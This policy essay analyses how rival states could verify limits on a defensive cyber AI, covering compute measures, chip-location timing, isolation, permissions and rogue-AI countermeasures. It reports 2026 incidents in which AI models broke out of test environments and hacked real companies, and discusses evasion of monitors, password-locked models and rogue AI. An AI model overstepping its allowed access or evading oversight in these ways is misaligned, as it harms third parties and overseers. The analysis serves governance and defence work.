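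Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures, but listed three drawbacks of using perplexity as the measure. The most important is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards the model for doing well at tasks such as writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), reports the figures Kaplan used to show the difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it is the weaker model.

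OpenAI's data show the same thing over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same on this measure as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older. It attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to later stages of training. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer could evade the limit by changing its training so that the measured loss got worse but the model did not, giving up almost nothing. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that doesn't do what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*,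 adds from the same exchange that companies could use a pause at the limit to find better ways of training.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss is log 16. If the other splits it into four tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its average loss is log 2, a quarter as much, although the predictions are equally good. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but not deliberate manipulation or the omission of reinforcement learning.

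Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. B would care about the last two because a defender that can hide its actions from monitors undermines the audit, and one that speeds up AI research could soon make the agreed limits obsolete.

None of these measures was designed for a defender AI, and perplexity is a poor measure of one. B could test A's model on fresh text in the sealed room, but A could have made the score worse on purpose, and much of the model's skill at finding software flaws might come from reinforcement learning rather than from predicting text. B would learn more from a direct test of hacking skill. But A would find it hard to accept a limit on that skill, because it needs a defender that can find the flaws in its own networks before an attacker does.

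## Geographic and network reach: where a system runs and what it can touch

If a rival can't reliably limit what a defender is able to do, it could try to limit where the defender operates. State A has promised that all its chips are at one declared site and that its AI acts only on A's own networks. For Jervis's forts, limiting location would also limit reach, because a gun that can't move can only hit what is within range. But an accelerator in A can reach a power station in B over a network in a fraction of a second, and even one in B's capital is harmless if it isn't connected to anything.

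### Timing the reply

The most promising way to check a chip's position is to time its answers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, explains the method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. B sets up a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number to sign with its secret key, as in attestation, and times the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, the time t between the challenge and the reply puts a ceiling on the distance:

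distance ≤ speed of light × t / 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 1 millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit is about 100 kilometres if the whole path is fibre.

A chip's operator can delay its reply to make the chip look further away than it is, but can't get a reply back faster than light could carry it. The reply time therefore sets a maximum distance to the chip. Satellite navigation offers no such guarantee, and IAPS cites researchers who faked a GPS signal for about $200.

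Real networks, however, are much slower than light, and their traffic takes detours. According to IAPS, a signal's round trip from Seoul takes about 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and about 349 to Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times further away. Chips that are where their owners say they are might fail a strict speed-of-light test more than half the time because their replies arrive too late.

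To avoid constant false alarms, B has to accept slower replies, and this gives A room to cheat. Suppose A moves an accelerator to a secret site and runs a private fibre line from there to a machine near B's server. The line adds delay, but the reply still passes if the delay fits within B's tolerance. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate how long such a line could be:

hidden distance = speed of light in fibre × (T − T_min) / 2

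Here T is the longest reply time the verifier accepts, and T_min is the shortest an honest chip can achieve. Each extra millisecond of tolerance means the chip could be about 100 kilometres of fibre farther away without being detected.

Their remedy is to put a 5G radio in the same package as the chip, so that the reply never passes through the owner's server, where other software makes the timing erratic. In simulations, a low-delay form of 5G cut the spread of honest reply times to 2.6 milliseconds, which let the verifier reject every reply relayed from 300 kilometres away. With ordinary 5G, the verifier caught every relayed reply only once the relay reached 2,000 kilometres. The simulations had only one chip in each radio cell, whereas a real cell might serve thousands. The design also assumes that a licensed phone company, not the chip's owner, runs the cell. That is reasonable for catching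 a smuggler, but a state that owns the chip may also license the phone company.

B would have similar doubts about the timing servers. IAPS cites work showing that an attacker who controls a third of them can shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 kilometres. B would therefore want its own server near A's site, perhaps in an embassy, or preferably in a sealed box inside the data centre. From an embassy, B probably could not tell the declared site from a secret annex 40 kilometres away. A box in the building with a 10-microsecond timing tolerance would limit any hidden fibre to about a kilometre.

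B's timing measures the distance to a key, and B has to assume that the key is still inside the chip. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might be able to extract it. A could then leave the key on a cheap computer beside the server and take the accelerator anywhere. Tee and Happel instead propose recognising each accelerator by measurable features of its hardware, and they re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

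Like attestation, a timing test covers only the chips that respond. With a central register of chips, B could at least ask about any that had stopped responding. But A would have to register every chip it owned, including any it made itself.

### Chip-location law and products

Most work on chip location aims to stop people smuggling American accelerators into China. The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Bill Huizenga sponsored a matching bill in the House. The act would have the Commerce Department require exported advanced chips to come with a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server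 maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

By July the bill's supporters expected it to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. Congress was still negotiating at the start of December. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a slate of chip bills for the package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

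Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that timing signals are only one of about four mechanisms the Commerce Department could choose under the committee's text. Periodic inspections are another, and the text doesn't require them to be a surprise. The text also rules out any reading that would require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. The act would therefore provide evidence of a chip's location but would not disable a chip in the wrong place.

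Nvidia already sells chips with the keys that a timing test needs, but its current software would not satisfy a rival. Its free service, Fleet Intelligence, lists a customer's accelerators by site and monitors them for faults. It can also check their identity and firmware, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it stressed that customers install it by choice and that Nvidia's chips contain no hardware tracking. Rajaraman and colleagues object that whoever runs the machines can remove the software.

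Nvidia may be able to do more. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that the company had privately assured him it could meet the location requirements. Nvidia's industry association has called those requirements "potentially infeasible". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Foster has nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

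Researchers mostly agree that timing is worth using against smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in their IAPS review *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate it as highly effective and non-invasive among methods that could be ready in about a year. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also favours timing backed by inspections, but warns of "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention.

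One shortcoming, which Avellar and Grunewald note, is that timing works only once someone has installed the chips and connected them to a network, so B would not see A stockpiling chips in crates. The ABM Treaty's negotiators faced the same problem with interceptors in warehouses, but they could count launchers instead.

Inspectors can be deceived. In the Super Micro case, the accused allegedly filled a site with non-working replica servers that carried copied labels and serial numbers, and one of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works, and suggest having a powered-on chip sign a message to confirm this. They also propose a cheaper test, in which the inspecting government picks serial numbers at random and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to an embassy. The disruption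 would be small, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators found that about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year anyway. The test would show B that the chips exist and that A can still get hold of them, but not that they had been at the declared site, because two days is long enough to fetch a chip from anywhere in A.

Verifying a chip's location is harder when the adversary is a rival state rather than a smuggler. IAPS's strictest category covers adversaries who will spend heavily and don't mind being caught, and it includes the harder cases of treaty verification. IAPS concedes that timing checks will not always be effective against these adversaries. A rival state may also refuse the technology. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the American bill seems to have added to Chinese suspicions about the security of Nvidia's chips.

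Such suspicions are partly reasonable. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers new ways into the chips. The risk depends on what the feature can do. A chip that only answers a timing server gives an attacker little to exploit. But in the design by Rajaraman and colleagues, a chip stops computing when its short-lived permit runs out, so anyone who jammed the radio link could shut down A's defender.

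Better hardware might make location less important. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a strong flexHEG would remove the need for location checks, because a verifier could trust its reports wherever the device was. Until such devices exist, the location of the chips still matters to B.

### A chip in one country and its user in another

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers who uses a chip as well as where it is. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing any. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026)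 had already called remote access "a path of least resistance" around the controls on physical exports.

The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Yet every chip it rented abroad could have passed a location test. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a chip's location as "only meaningful in context". An unsigned design note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, accepts this limitation and leaves cloud use in permitted countries to other methods.

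The same gap would weaken A's promise to B. A could keep its 10,000 declared accelerators where it said they were and rent another 30,000 in a third country to run a second copy of the defender. Location checks would not reveal this, because the rented chips would be at their registered addresses. B would need to know who the data centre's customers were, and even then A could rent through a shell company. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing cloud companies provide to each customer, but rate this as only moderately effective and fairly intrusive. Huizenga (2026) at least recognises the problem in an amendment drafted for the House defence bill, which calls for ways to tell whether someone has "illegally diverted or accessed" a chip.

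Location proofs are therefore most useful in support of other checks. If B has network taps on A's data centre, it wants to know that the accelerators behind those taps are still there. A timing server inside the building could confirm this every few minutes, and if A moved a few thousand accelerators elsewhere, B would soon notice missing replies. But B could not use the proof to determine what the accelerators could reach.

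### Isolation, one-way links and monitored exits

Physical isolation, or an air gap, is the strictest limit on what a system can reach. The data centre has no cable or radio link to the outside world. B's inspectors could trace the cables, search for transmitters and seal the ducts. These checks could confirm quite a lot, because a new connection needs hardware that someone has to bring in and plug in. But plugging in a cable takes minutes, so B would need cameras or sensors between visits. Staff could also carry files out on a drive. Isolation also makes it harder to prove where a chip is, since the chip can't respond to a server outside. The timing server would have to be on the site, with some agreed way of getting its results out.

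A one-way link lets data travel in only one direction. Engineers can build one with a light source at one end of a fibre, a detector at the other and no fibre running back. Because the direction depends on the hardware rather than a setting, an inspector can confirm it by examining a few simple parts, as with the glass splitters in Cankaya's audit design. The inspector would still have to rule out a second link elsewhere in the building.

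The direction of a one-way link matters a great deal to B. If data can only enter, the defender can study reports of attacks from all over A but can't touch another computer, which is about as reassuring to B as a working system could be. If data can only leave, outsiders will find it much harder to break in, but B gets much less reassurance. Without replies, it would be difficult for A to carry out an attack that requires exploring a target's network, but A could still send out an attack prepared in advance.

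The third option, a monitored exit, allows traffic both ways but only through agreed points, where equipment records it and may block destinations not on a list. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a combination that could support this, with special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate, mutually verified centre that analyses the records without exposing their contents. B could confirm that the equipment was in place and that the recorded traffic went only to listed addresses. However, A could change the list in software as quickly as it could change any other permission.

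A list of permitted addresses also limits only which machines the defender can contact directly. Suppose the defender may contact a hospital in A, and the hospital's server can contact the whole internet. The defender could install a program on that server and use it to attack B. B's equipment at the data centre's exit would record what looked like an ordinary repair to a hospital computer. To prevent this, B would have to inspect the contents of the repair or monitor every connection between A and the rest of the world. A would be unlikely to allow that, and few states could manage it.

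Isolation and active defence conflict. A defender that only analyses malicious software can work behind a one-way link, but one that has to patch two million computers needs traffic in both directions to learn which ones are vulnerable, install the changes and check whether they worked. It also needs permission to alter other people's machines. An attacker wants that permission too, because anyone who can install a patch can usually install other software.

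A could keep the powerful model isolated and have people carry each patch out, test it and distribute it through ordinary update systems. B could inspect a sample of the patches before they left. This might be fast enough for a flaw that attackers have not yet found, but far too slow against a rogue AI that was already spreading between machines. A could shorten the delay by putting small, simple programs with a few fixed powers, such as disconnecting an infected machine, on the two million computers. B would then have to check software across a whole country as well as one data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* considers a related case, the detailed regulation of mobile AI-enabled devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, and is pessimistic because of the political obstacles.

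### When owners misjudge reach

In 2026 several leading developers discovered that they had been wrong about what their own systems could reach. We have assumed so far that A knows what its system can reach, and that assumption may not hold.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned but found no sign that the models had tried to conceal it.

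Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Its responders must now pause the activity that triggered an alert unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

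These cases do not show how often containment fails, since that would require knowing how many tests went as planned. Anthropic was also testing hacking, so the models were already trying to break into something. A defender on routine duty might behave more cautiously, but it would always have live connections, which the test models were not meant to have.

The most important lesson for B is that a sincere promise about a boundary can be wrong. Anthropic's testers, if asked beforehand whether the models could reach the outside world, would presumably have said no and meant it. An inspector who read the test plan would have concluded the same. B should therefore give little weight to descriptions of a boundary, even honest ones, and ask for attempts to get through it. A should want such attempts too, for its own sake.

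The incidents also strengthen the case for physical limits over configured ones, because a configuration error can't open a connection where there is no cable. A large network needs constant changes to its settings, and small error rates add up. Suppose A makes 500 such changes a year and one in 1,000 accidentally opens a route to the outside. The chance of at least one opening in a year is then about 39 percent.

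B would also struggle to interpret a breach. If A's defender turned up inside B's electricity company, A might say that someone had misconfigured it, and after 2026 that explanation would be quite believable even if A had done it on purpose. To prove that the breach was an accident, A would have to show B the defender's instructions and network logs, which are among the records A least wants to share.

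An agreement could avoid some of this argument by making A responsible for any entry into B's networks, whatever the cause. A could still promise to keep the defender in its own networks, but it should add promises it can still keep after a mistake: to stop the system, tell B within hours and hand over a list of the machines the system touched. B could check part of that list against its own computers.

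## Permissions: systems that can act only in defence

Permissions determine what a defender may do to the machines within its reach. State A's original promise, that its AI would only find, isolate and delete hostile software, was largely about permissions. If State B could be sure that the AI would do nothing else, it would have much less reason to care how many chips A owned or where A kept them.

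### Active shields

In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler described the active shield, a weapon or system that can act only in defence. He argued that defence had until then needed "weapons that are also useful for offense". Patell and Guest explain that better sensors and computers might change this, because a weapon could check its circumstances before acting. A weapon that could fire only after an enemy had attacked would be useless for starting a war.

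Patell and Guest set three conditions for a shield to reassure a rival. The rival must be confident that the system is a shield, that its owner can't tamper with it, and that the owner isn't building replacements without the constraint. Shields must also make up a large enough part of the owner's arsenal, since a state with plenty of ordinary weapons could attack with those instead. Finally, the owner shouldn't be able to unlock the shield by faking an attack, and enemies shouldn't be able to keep it locked by hiding a real one from the system.

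A's defender does not meet the first condition, because attestation can show B which model is running but not that the model can only defend. Whether it meets the second is harder to judge. If A also has a cyber command with skilled hackers and unrestricted AI, B is exposed whatever the defender is permitted to do. But B already faces that threat, and may only want to know that the new system doesn't add to it. Patell and Guest need the stricter condition because they ask how the United States could show that it would not overpower its rivals by any means.

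Even a purely defensive system might add to the threat. By keeping B's hackers out of A's networks, it could protect A from retaliation after A's cyber command had struck first. The missile interceptors that the ABM Treaty limited could likewise have protected a country that struck first.

Foresight Institute's *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* proposes having many active shields that distrust and monitor one another, so that the rest could overpower any that went wrong. B would then rely on its own defender as well as on proof about A's. The proposal addresses physical dangers such as drones and engineered germs, and the institute is openly alarmed by how much surveillance it would require. B's defender would also have to be roughly as good as A's, which a state behind in AI can't count on.

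### Recognising a place and recognising an attack

Patell and Guest think narrower constraints than "never strike first" may be more practical. One is a geofence, a rule that disables a system outside a permitted area. Their example is an American Minuteman III missile that shuts itself down on entering an adversary's airspace, although it has the range to go further. Its computer only has to determine the missile's location. Civilian satellite-navigation receivers are a modest precedent. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, consumer models must shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide long-range missiles.

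An enemy can also spoof a geofence with a fake GPS signal, which is cheap to produce. The false position could shut down A's weapons over A's own soil. But preventing this is a single, well-defined engineering problem, and the two governments can usually agree on where a border runs.

A rule against striking first is much harder to automate, because the system has to judge whether an attack has occurred. Suppose A's defender may enter foreign computers only after a foreign state has attacked A. A could rent a server in B, use it to attack one of its own ministries, and so unlock the defender. The defender could also be unlocked by mistake. If A's sensors flagged 1,000 harmless events a day, and the system mistook one in 10,000 for an attack, this would happen about 36 times a year.

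Whether it is easier to hide an attack or to fake one depends on the evidence the system uses. Patell and Guest suggest that jamming a signed message may be easier than forging one, which would favour an enemy trying to keep the defensive system locked. With physical sensors such as radar, it may be easier to produce a false alarm than to hide an attack completely, which would favour an owner looking for an excuse to unlock the system.

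For a defender AI, the nearest equivalent to a geofence is a list of the machines it may act on. It is far easier to determine whether a computer is on A's list than whether B has attacked, and the two states can agree on the list in advance. A permitted machine may still pass an attack on to others, but B would do better to ask A for such a list than for a promise never to strike first.

### What the locks on nuclear weapons prove

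Patell and Guest cite permissive action links, which prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, as a precedent for a state putting locks on its own weapons. These links show that a military will accept locks on even its most important weapons. But they restrain individuals, not the military as a whole. They wouldn't stop A's government, which would have the codes, from ordering an attack, and B is more worried about that than about a disobedient officer in A.

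The history of these locks also suggests how a state might react to one that a rival helped design. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union to help it keep central control of its weapons. When the United States considered sharing similar technology with Pakistan, the Pakistani government worried that the Americans might be able to stop it from using its own weapons. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, no method available at the time could resolve that worry. If B could inspect a lock on A's defender closely enough to trust it, A would have the same worry about that lock.

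Ordinary locks would still have a limited use. If changing the defender's permissions required keys held by two or three officials in different ministries, no engineer could do it alone, and more people would know about a deliberate breach.

### Training a system to refuse

Developers might build the restraint into the AI instead of adding a lock. Aarne and Petrie imagine an autonomous drone controlled by a language model or its successor. Such a model might understand "offence" and "defence" roughly as people do, and its developers could verifiably train it to refuse offensive tasks without writing a rule for every situation. Aarne and Petrie call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report, and it would depend on a mature version of flexHEG.

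Aarne and Petrie also doubt that the distinction between defence and attack is clear enough. For example, it is unclear whether a drone acts in defence if it destroys a missile launcher on enemy territory just before the launcher fires. They think further training might specify such cases, and hope that at least the extremes would be clear, so that conquering a country could no longer pass as defence. Many cases in between would still be disputed. If someone is attacking state A through a server in state B, A may sincerely regard wiping the server as defence while B sincerely regards it as an attack. The two states would have to agree on how to classify such cases before anyone could train a model to do it.

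A drone's owner might also replace its restricted chip with an unrestricted one when war came. Aarne and Petrie list this as an open problem, along with how a rival could check, without learning too much about the rest of the drone, that the chip was hard to replace. In a data centre, A could get around any limit held in software without replacing hardware, by loading a different model onto the same accelerators.

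The training may also be unreliable. Patell and Guest regard making an AI reliably refuse certain requests as an unsolved problem. If B tried 10,000 hostile requests on A's model and it refused them all, B could be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate on similar requests was below three in 10,000. But A can keep trying until a request succeeds. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000, A would need about 10,000 attempts on average, and a site that answers 8.5 million requests a day could process that many in under two minutes.

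A could also lie to the model, for example by telling it that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's testers told Claude this by mistake in 2026.

Patell and Guest point out that anyone who has the model's weights can remove its refusals with a little more training. A matching fingerprint would show B that A hadn't done this to the copy on the declared chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* mentions early research on making models extremely hard to retrain, which would protect the refusals in other copies too. But evaluators sometimes retrain a model slightly to bring out abilities it is hiding, and this test wouldn't work on a model that resists retraining. B might then miss a "password-locked" model, which seems harmless until someone enters a secret phrase.

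### AI inside military devices

Drones and other mobile weapons are the hardest case that *Verification for International AI Governance* considers. It rates the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort, a worse forecast than it gives for data centres.

The obstacles to verification are largely political, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. Inspectors might confirm that a drone's AI has no access to the trigger, but they would probably learn much else about the drone in the process. The owner could have a remote computer send the firing signal, but the drone would then need constant contact, which an enemy can jam. The owner could also show that the drone has too little computing power to operate alone.

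Proving that a drone contains an approved model is harder still, since the owner can update the software after the inspection. Engineers might one day bind a model to its device so that neither works without the other, but that would rule out the updates that modern weapons often need.

The remaining approach is to log what each device does and have the device produce cryptographic commitments to those logs. A neutral facility analyses the full records later, perhaps years after a war. This needs little new technology, but a state might refuse to disclose its records even after a delay, and its rivals might be unwilling to wait. International talks on autonomous weapons have been moving towards softer measures, which each state adopts and interprets for itself.

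A's defender would face some of these problems if it placed small programs on two million computers across the country. The programs would be scattered, sensitive and in constant need of updates, though they are not weapons. Logging would work better for them than for drones, because most of them are always online. A could combine a day's records from all two million into a single commitment using a Merkle tree, which repeatedly merges pairs of codes until one is left. To prove later that the total included a particular computer's record, A would have to produce only about 21 further codes, since 2^21 is just over two million.

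### The American and Chinese statements of November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, also quotes him as saying that superintelligence should not be "autonomous for major military actions". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi had called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it.

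Press accounts of the agreement rely on Bessent's remarks to CNBC, not on a published text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. It is therefore unclear what counts as a "major" action, whether a cyberattack could be one, or how either government could check the other's compliance.

If one percent of A's 8.5 million daily requests led the defender AI to act, people would have 85,000 actions a day to approve. At a minute each, that would occupy about 177 people for an eight-hour shift, and they would probably soon be approving everything. Human approval is more practical for rare and serious steps, such as entering a foreign computer. An officer could sign each one with a personal key, and the log would keep the signature. B could then confirm that someone had used the key, though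 not that anyone had thought about the decision. A human can also order an attack, so requiring approval protects B more from accidents than from aggression.

### Five permissions and their logs

A and B would do better to negotiate over specific actions than over "defence" in general. The table ranks five permissions from least to most useful for attacking B. The first four apply only to machines on A's own networks.

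| Permission | Use in an attack on B | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Slight: A could cut off B's companies or diplomats in A | The machine, the time, the reason, and when A reconnected it |
| Delete software | Limited: A could destroy B's data on servers in A, or evidence of a breach | A sealed copy of each file, which B's software could examine |
| Read code and traffic | Considerable: A could find flaws in software that B uses too | What the AI read and reported, but not who used the report |
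| Patch a machine | Great: A could plant hidden access, including in products it exports | The exact patch, which the auditor could rebuild and test |
| Act on a foreign machine | Greatest: A could attack B directly | Destination addresses, which B could compare with its own records |

The ranking is a judgement, and some attacks would change it. Reading damages nothing, but it ranks above deletion because a flaw found in A's hospital software may work just as well against a hospital in B, while deletion mostly harms machines A already controls.

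Auditing a patch raises a problem of timing. If B's experts saw the patch before A had installed it everywhere, they would learn about a flaw that A's computers still had, but if they waited until afterwards, a malicious patch would already have run. The sealed room from Cankaya's design for auditing workloads would help, because software could examine the patch there and release only a verdict.

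A complete ban on A acting on foreign machines is much easier to audit than a partial one, because any such action in the log is a breach. If A may act on them in some circumstances, the two sides have to argue about whether each case qualified.

A log is useful only if it is complete, and a dishonest owner would leave out the worst entries. To check for gaps, inspectors could pick some of A's computers at random and compare their software with the recorded changes. Isolating a machine leaves less evidence once A has reconnected it, so B would have to rely on complaints from the machine's owner. Reading data leaves hardly any trace outside the data centre, so gaps in that part of the log are the hardest to find.

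### An approved model with a forbidden job

Most breaches leave a trace that a machine can detect, such as a changed fingerprint or an unexplained reading on a power meter. But if A gives the approved model a forbidden job, all these checks pass, because the chips are genuine, the model is the right one, and a re-run reproduces its answer exactly.

Suppose A asks its defender to look for flaws in the software that controls water pumps used in both A and B. The defender finds a flaw, and A's engineers fix it in A's pumps, but A's intelligence service keeps a copy of the finding to use against B's. A would have made the same request and received the same answer if it had wanted only to protect its own water supply. Aarne and Petrie note that misuse often lies in what people do with a result rather than in the computation that produced it.

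A could also build a weapon through steps that are each normal defensive work, such as finding a flaw, testing whether it is serious, and writing a program to demonstrate it. Random sampling is a poor way to connect these steps. If B checks 3,000 of a day's 8.5 million requests, the chance that its sample includes two particular requests is about one in eight million. B would learn more by choosing fewer starting points and following each project from beginning to end.

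Two more rules would make this kind of misuse harder. The first would let the defender study only software that A uses, which an auditor could check against an inventory. A could get round this by installing a single copy of whatever B uses, but that would look odd if it happened often. The second would require A to report every flaw the defender finds in a commercial product to the manufacturer within, say, 30 days. If the defender found 400 such flaws in a year, software in the sealed room could compare them all with A's reports, and B would learn only how many A had not reported.

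The reporting rule has the advantage of replacing a question about A's intentions with one about whether A sent a message. The rule would also help B, whose pumps would get the same repair. But A could exploit a flaw during the 30 days. A might well refuse the rule, because governments with capable spy agencies sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use.

### The next model

Even if B could confirm that A's present model only ever defended, A would want a better one next year, and the present model would probably help to build it. Patell and Guest suggest a rule that each model passes on: it helps to develop a successor only if the successor will carry the same guarantees, including this one. They expect this to be extremely difficult. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of inheriting the rule intact, the chance that it survived ten generations would be

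0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

A technique that made a model protect its rules from change might also make the model resist developers trying to correct a mistake, and someone could use the same technique to make harmful rules permanent.

It would be simpler for B to test and approve every new version before A's declared chips may run it. But attackers change their methods constantly, and if each test took 30 days, A's defender would always be at least a month out of date. A could instead keep the model unchanged and give it a regularly updated database of threats to consult. B would then want to inspect the database, because text that a model reads can change how it behaves, and A would be reluctant to share it because it would reveal A's weak points.

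Approval does not stop A from training a successor on undeclared compute. Patell and Guest discuss a mechanism that would automatically lock or destroy some of a state's important assets if the state broke its commitments. They suggest, very tentatively, that building an unrestricted AI could also trigger the mechanism. It would need evidence of the project that A was trying to hide, so it would be a way to punish A once B had found the successor, but would be little help in finding it.

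Aarne and Petrie raise a further difficulty about when to negotiate. They distinguish guarantees that a state's AI won't threaten other countries' sovereignty from guarantees that preserve the balance of power. A limit on permissions is closer to the first kind, which leading states prefer because it lets them keep getting stronger. A state that is behind may be too weak to demand new rules by the time its rival invents a weapon that the existing ones don't cover. B therefore has reason to ask for limits on A's overall capability, or for a share in A's best models, while it still has leverage. Either would require A to give up far more than a promise about permissions would.

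## What a rogue AI could gain from the defender's limits

State A's promises to State B would also restrain A's defender AI against attackers that have promised nothing. If strong security at home is enough to stop a rogue AI, A can do most of the work within its limits. But if stopping it means pursuing it across other people's computers, nearly every limit would hinder that.

### An AI that hunts another AI

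In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He examines three responses the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools sent after the rogue AI.

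The alternatives to AI tools are grim. Damaging electronics across a tenth of the world's land with electromagnetic pulses might take about 150 nuclear detonations, which other nuclear powers would probably mistake for a first strike. Shutting down the internet would do enormous economic harm and at best slow the rogue AI's spread, without removing it from the machines it already controlled.

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tool. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power to deny it to the rogue. A hunter/killer AI would find the rogue on the machines it had infected and delete it. To do that, the hunter would have to break into new computers, keep running there, and beat an opponent that adapts and may have a lot of computing power. It would also have to stay under human control, or at least share human aims.

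A defender that did all this would break almost every promise A has made to B. It would act on machines that A doesn't own, many of them abroad. It would leave copies of itself on those machines, so it would no longer be contained in the declared site. Most of the machines could not attest to what they were running. The defender would probably have to choose its moves faster than an officer could approve them.

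Vermeer mainly doubts that one system can be both powerful enough and controllable enough. A hunter with less independence than the rogue might lose to it, and guardrails that kept the hunter obedient might slow it down too much. Vermeer would like digital vermin to have an off-switch so that people could remove them after the crisis. B would probably consider the switch essential, but Vermeer treats it as optional, partly because the rogue might find and use it.

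The hunter's best advantage is computing power. Its owner could give it whole data centres, while a rogue would have to steal computing power from many defended machines. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the handicap of human control, if an AI's ability depends on the computing power available to it. A tight compute cap could therefore remove the one advantage that makes a controlled hunter plausible.

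Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary, and he had no hunter to test. He still thinks AI tools are more likely to work than pulses or a shutdown. His doubts also apply to an extreme case, in which the rogue is already almost everywhere. If it occupied only a few known data centres, the authorities could cut the power, and a limit on A's defender would not stop them.

### Telling a rogue from a rival

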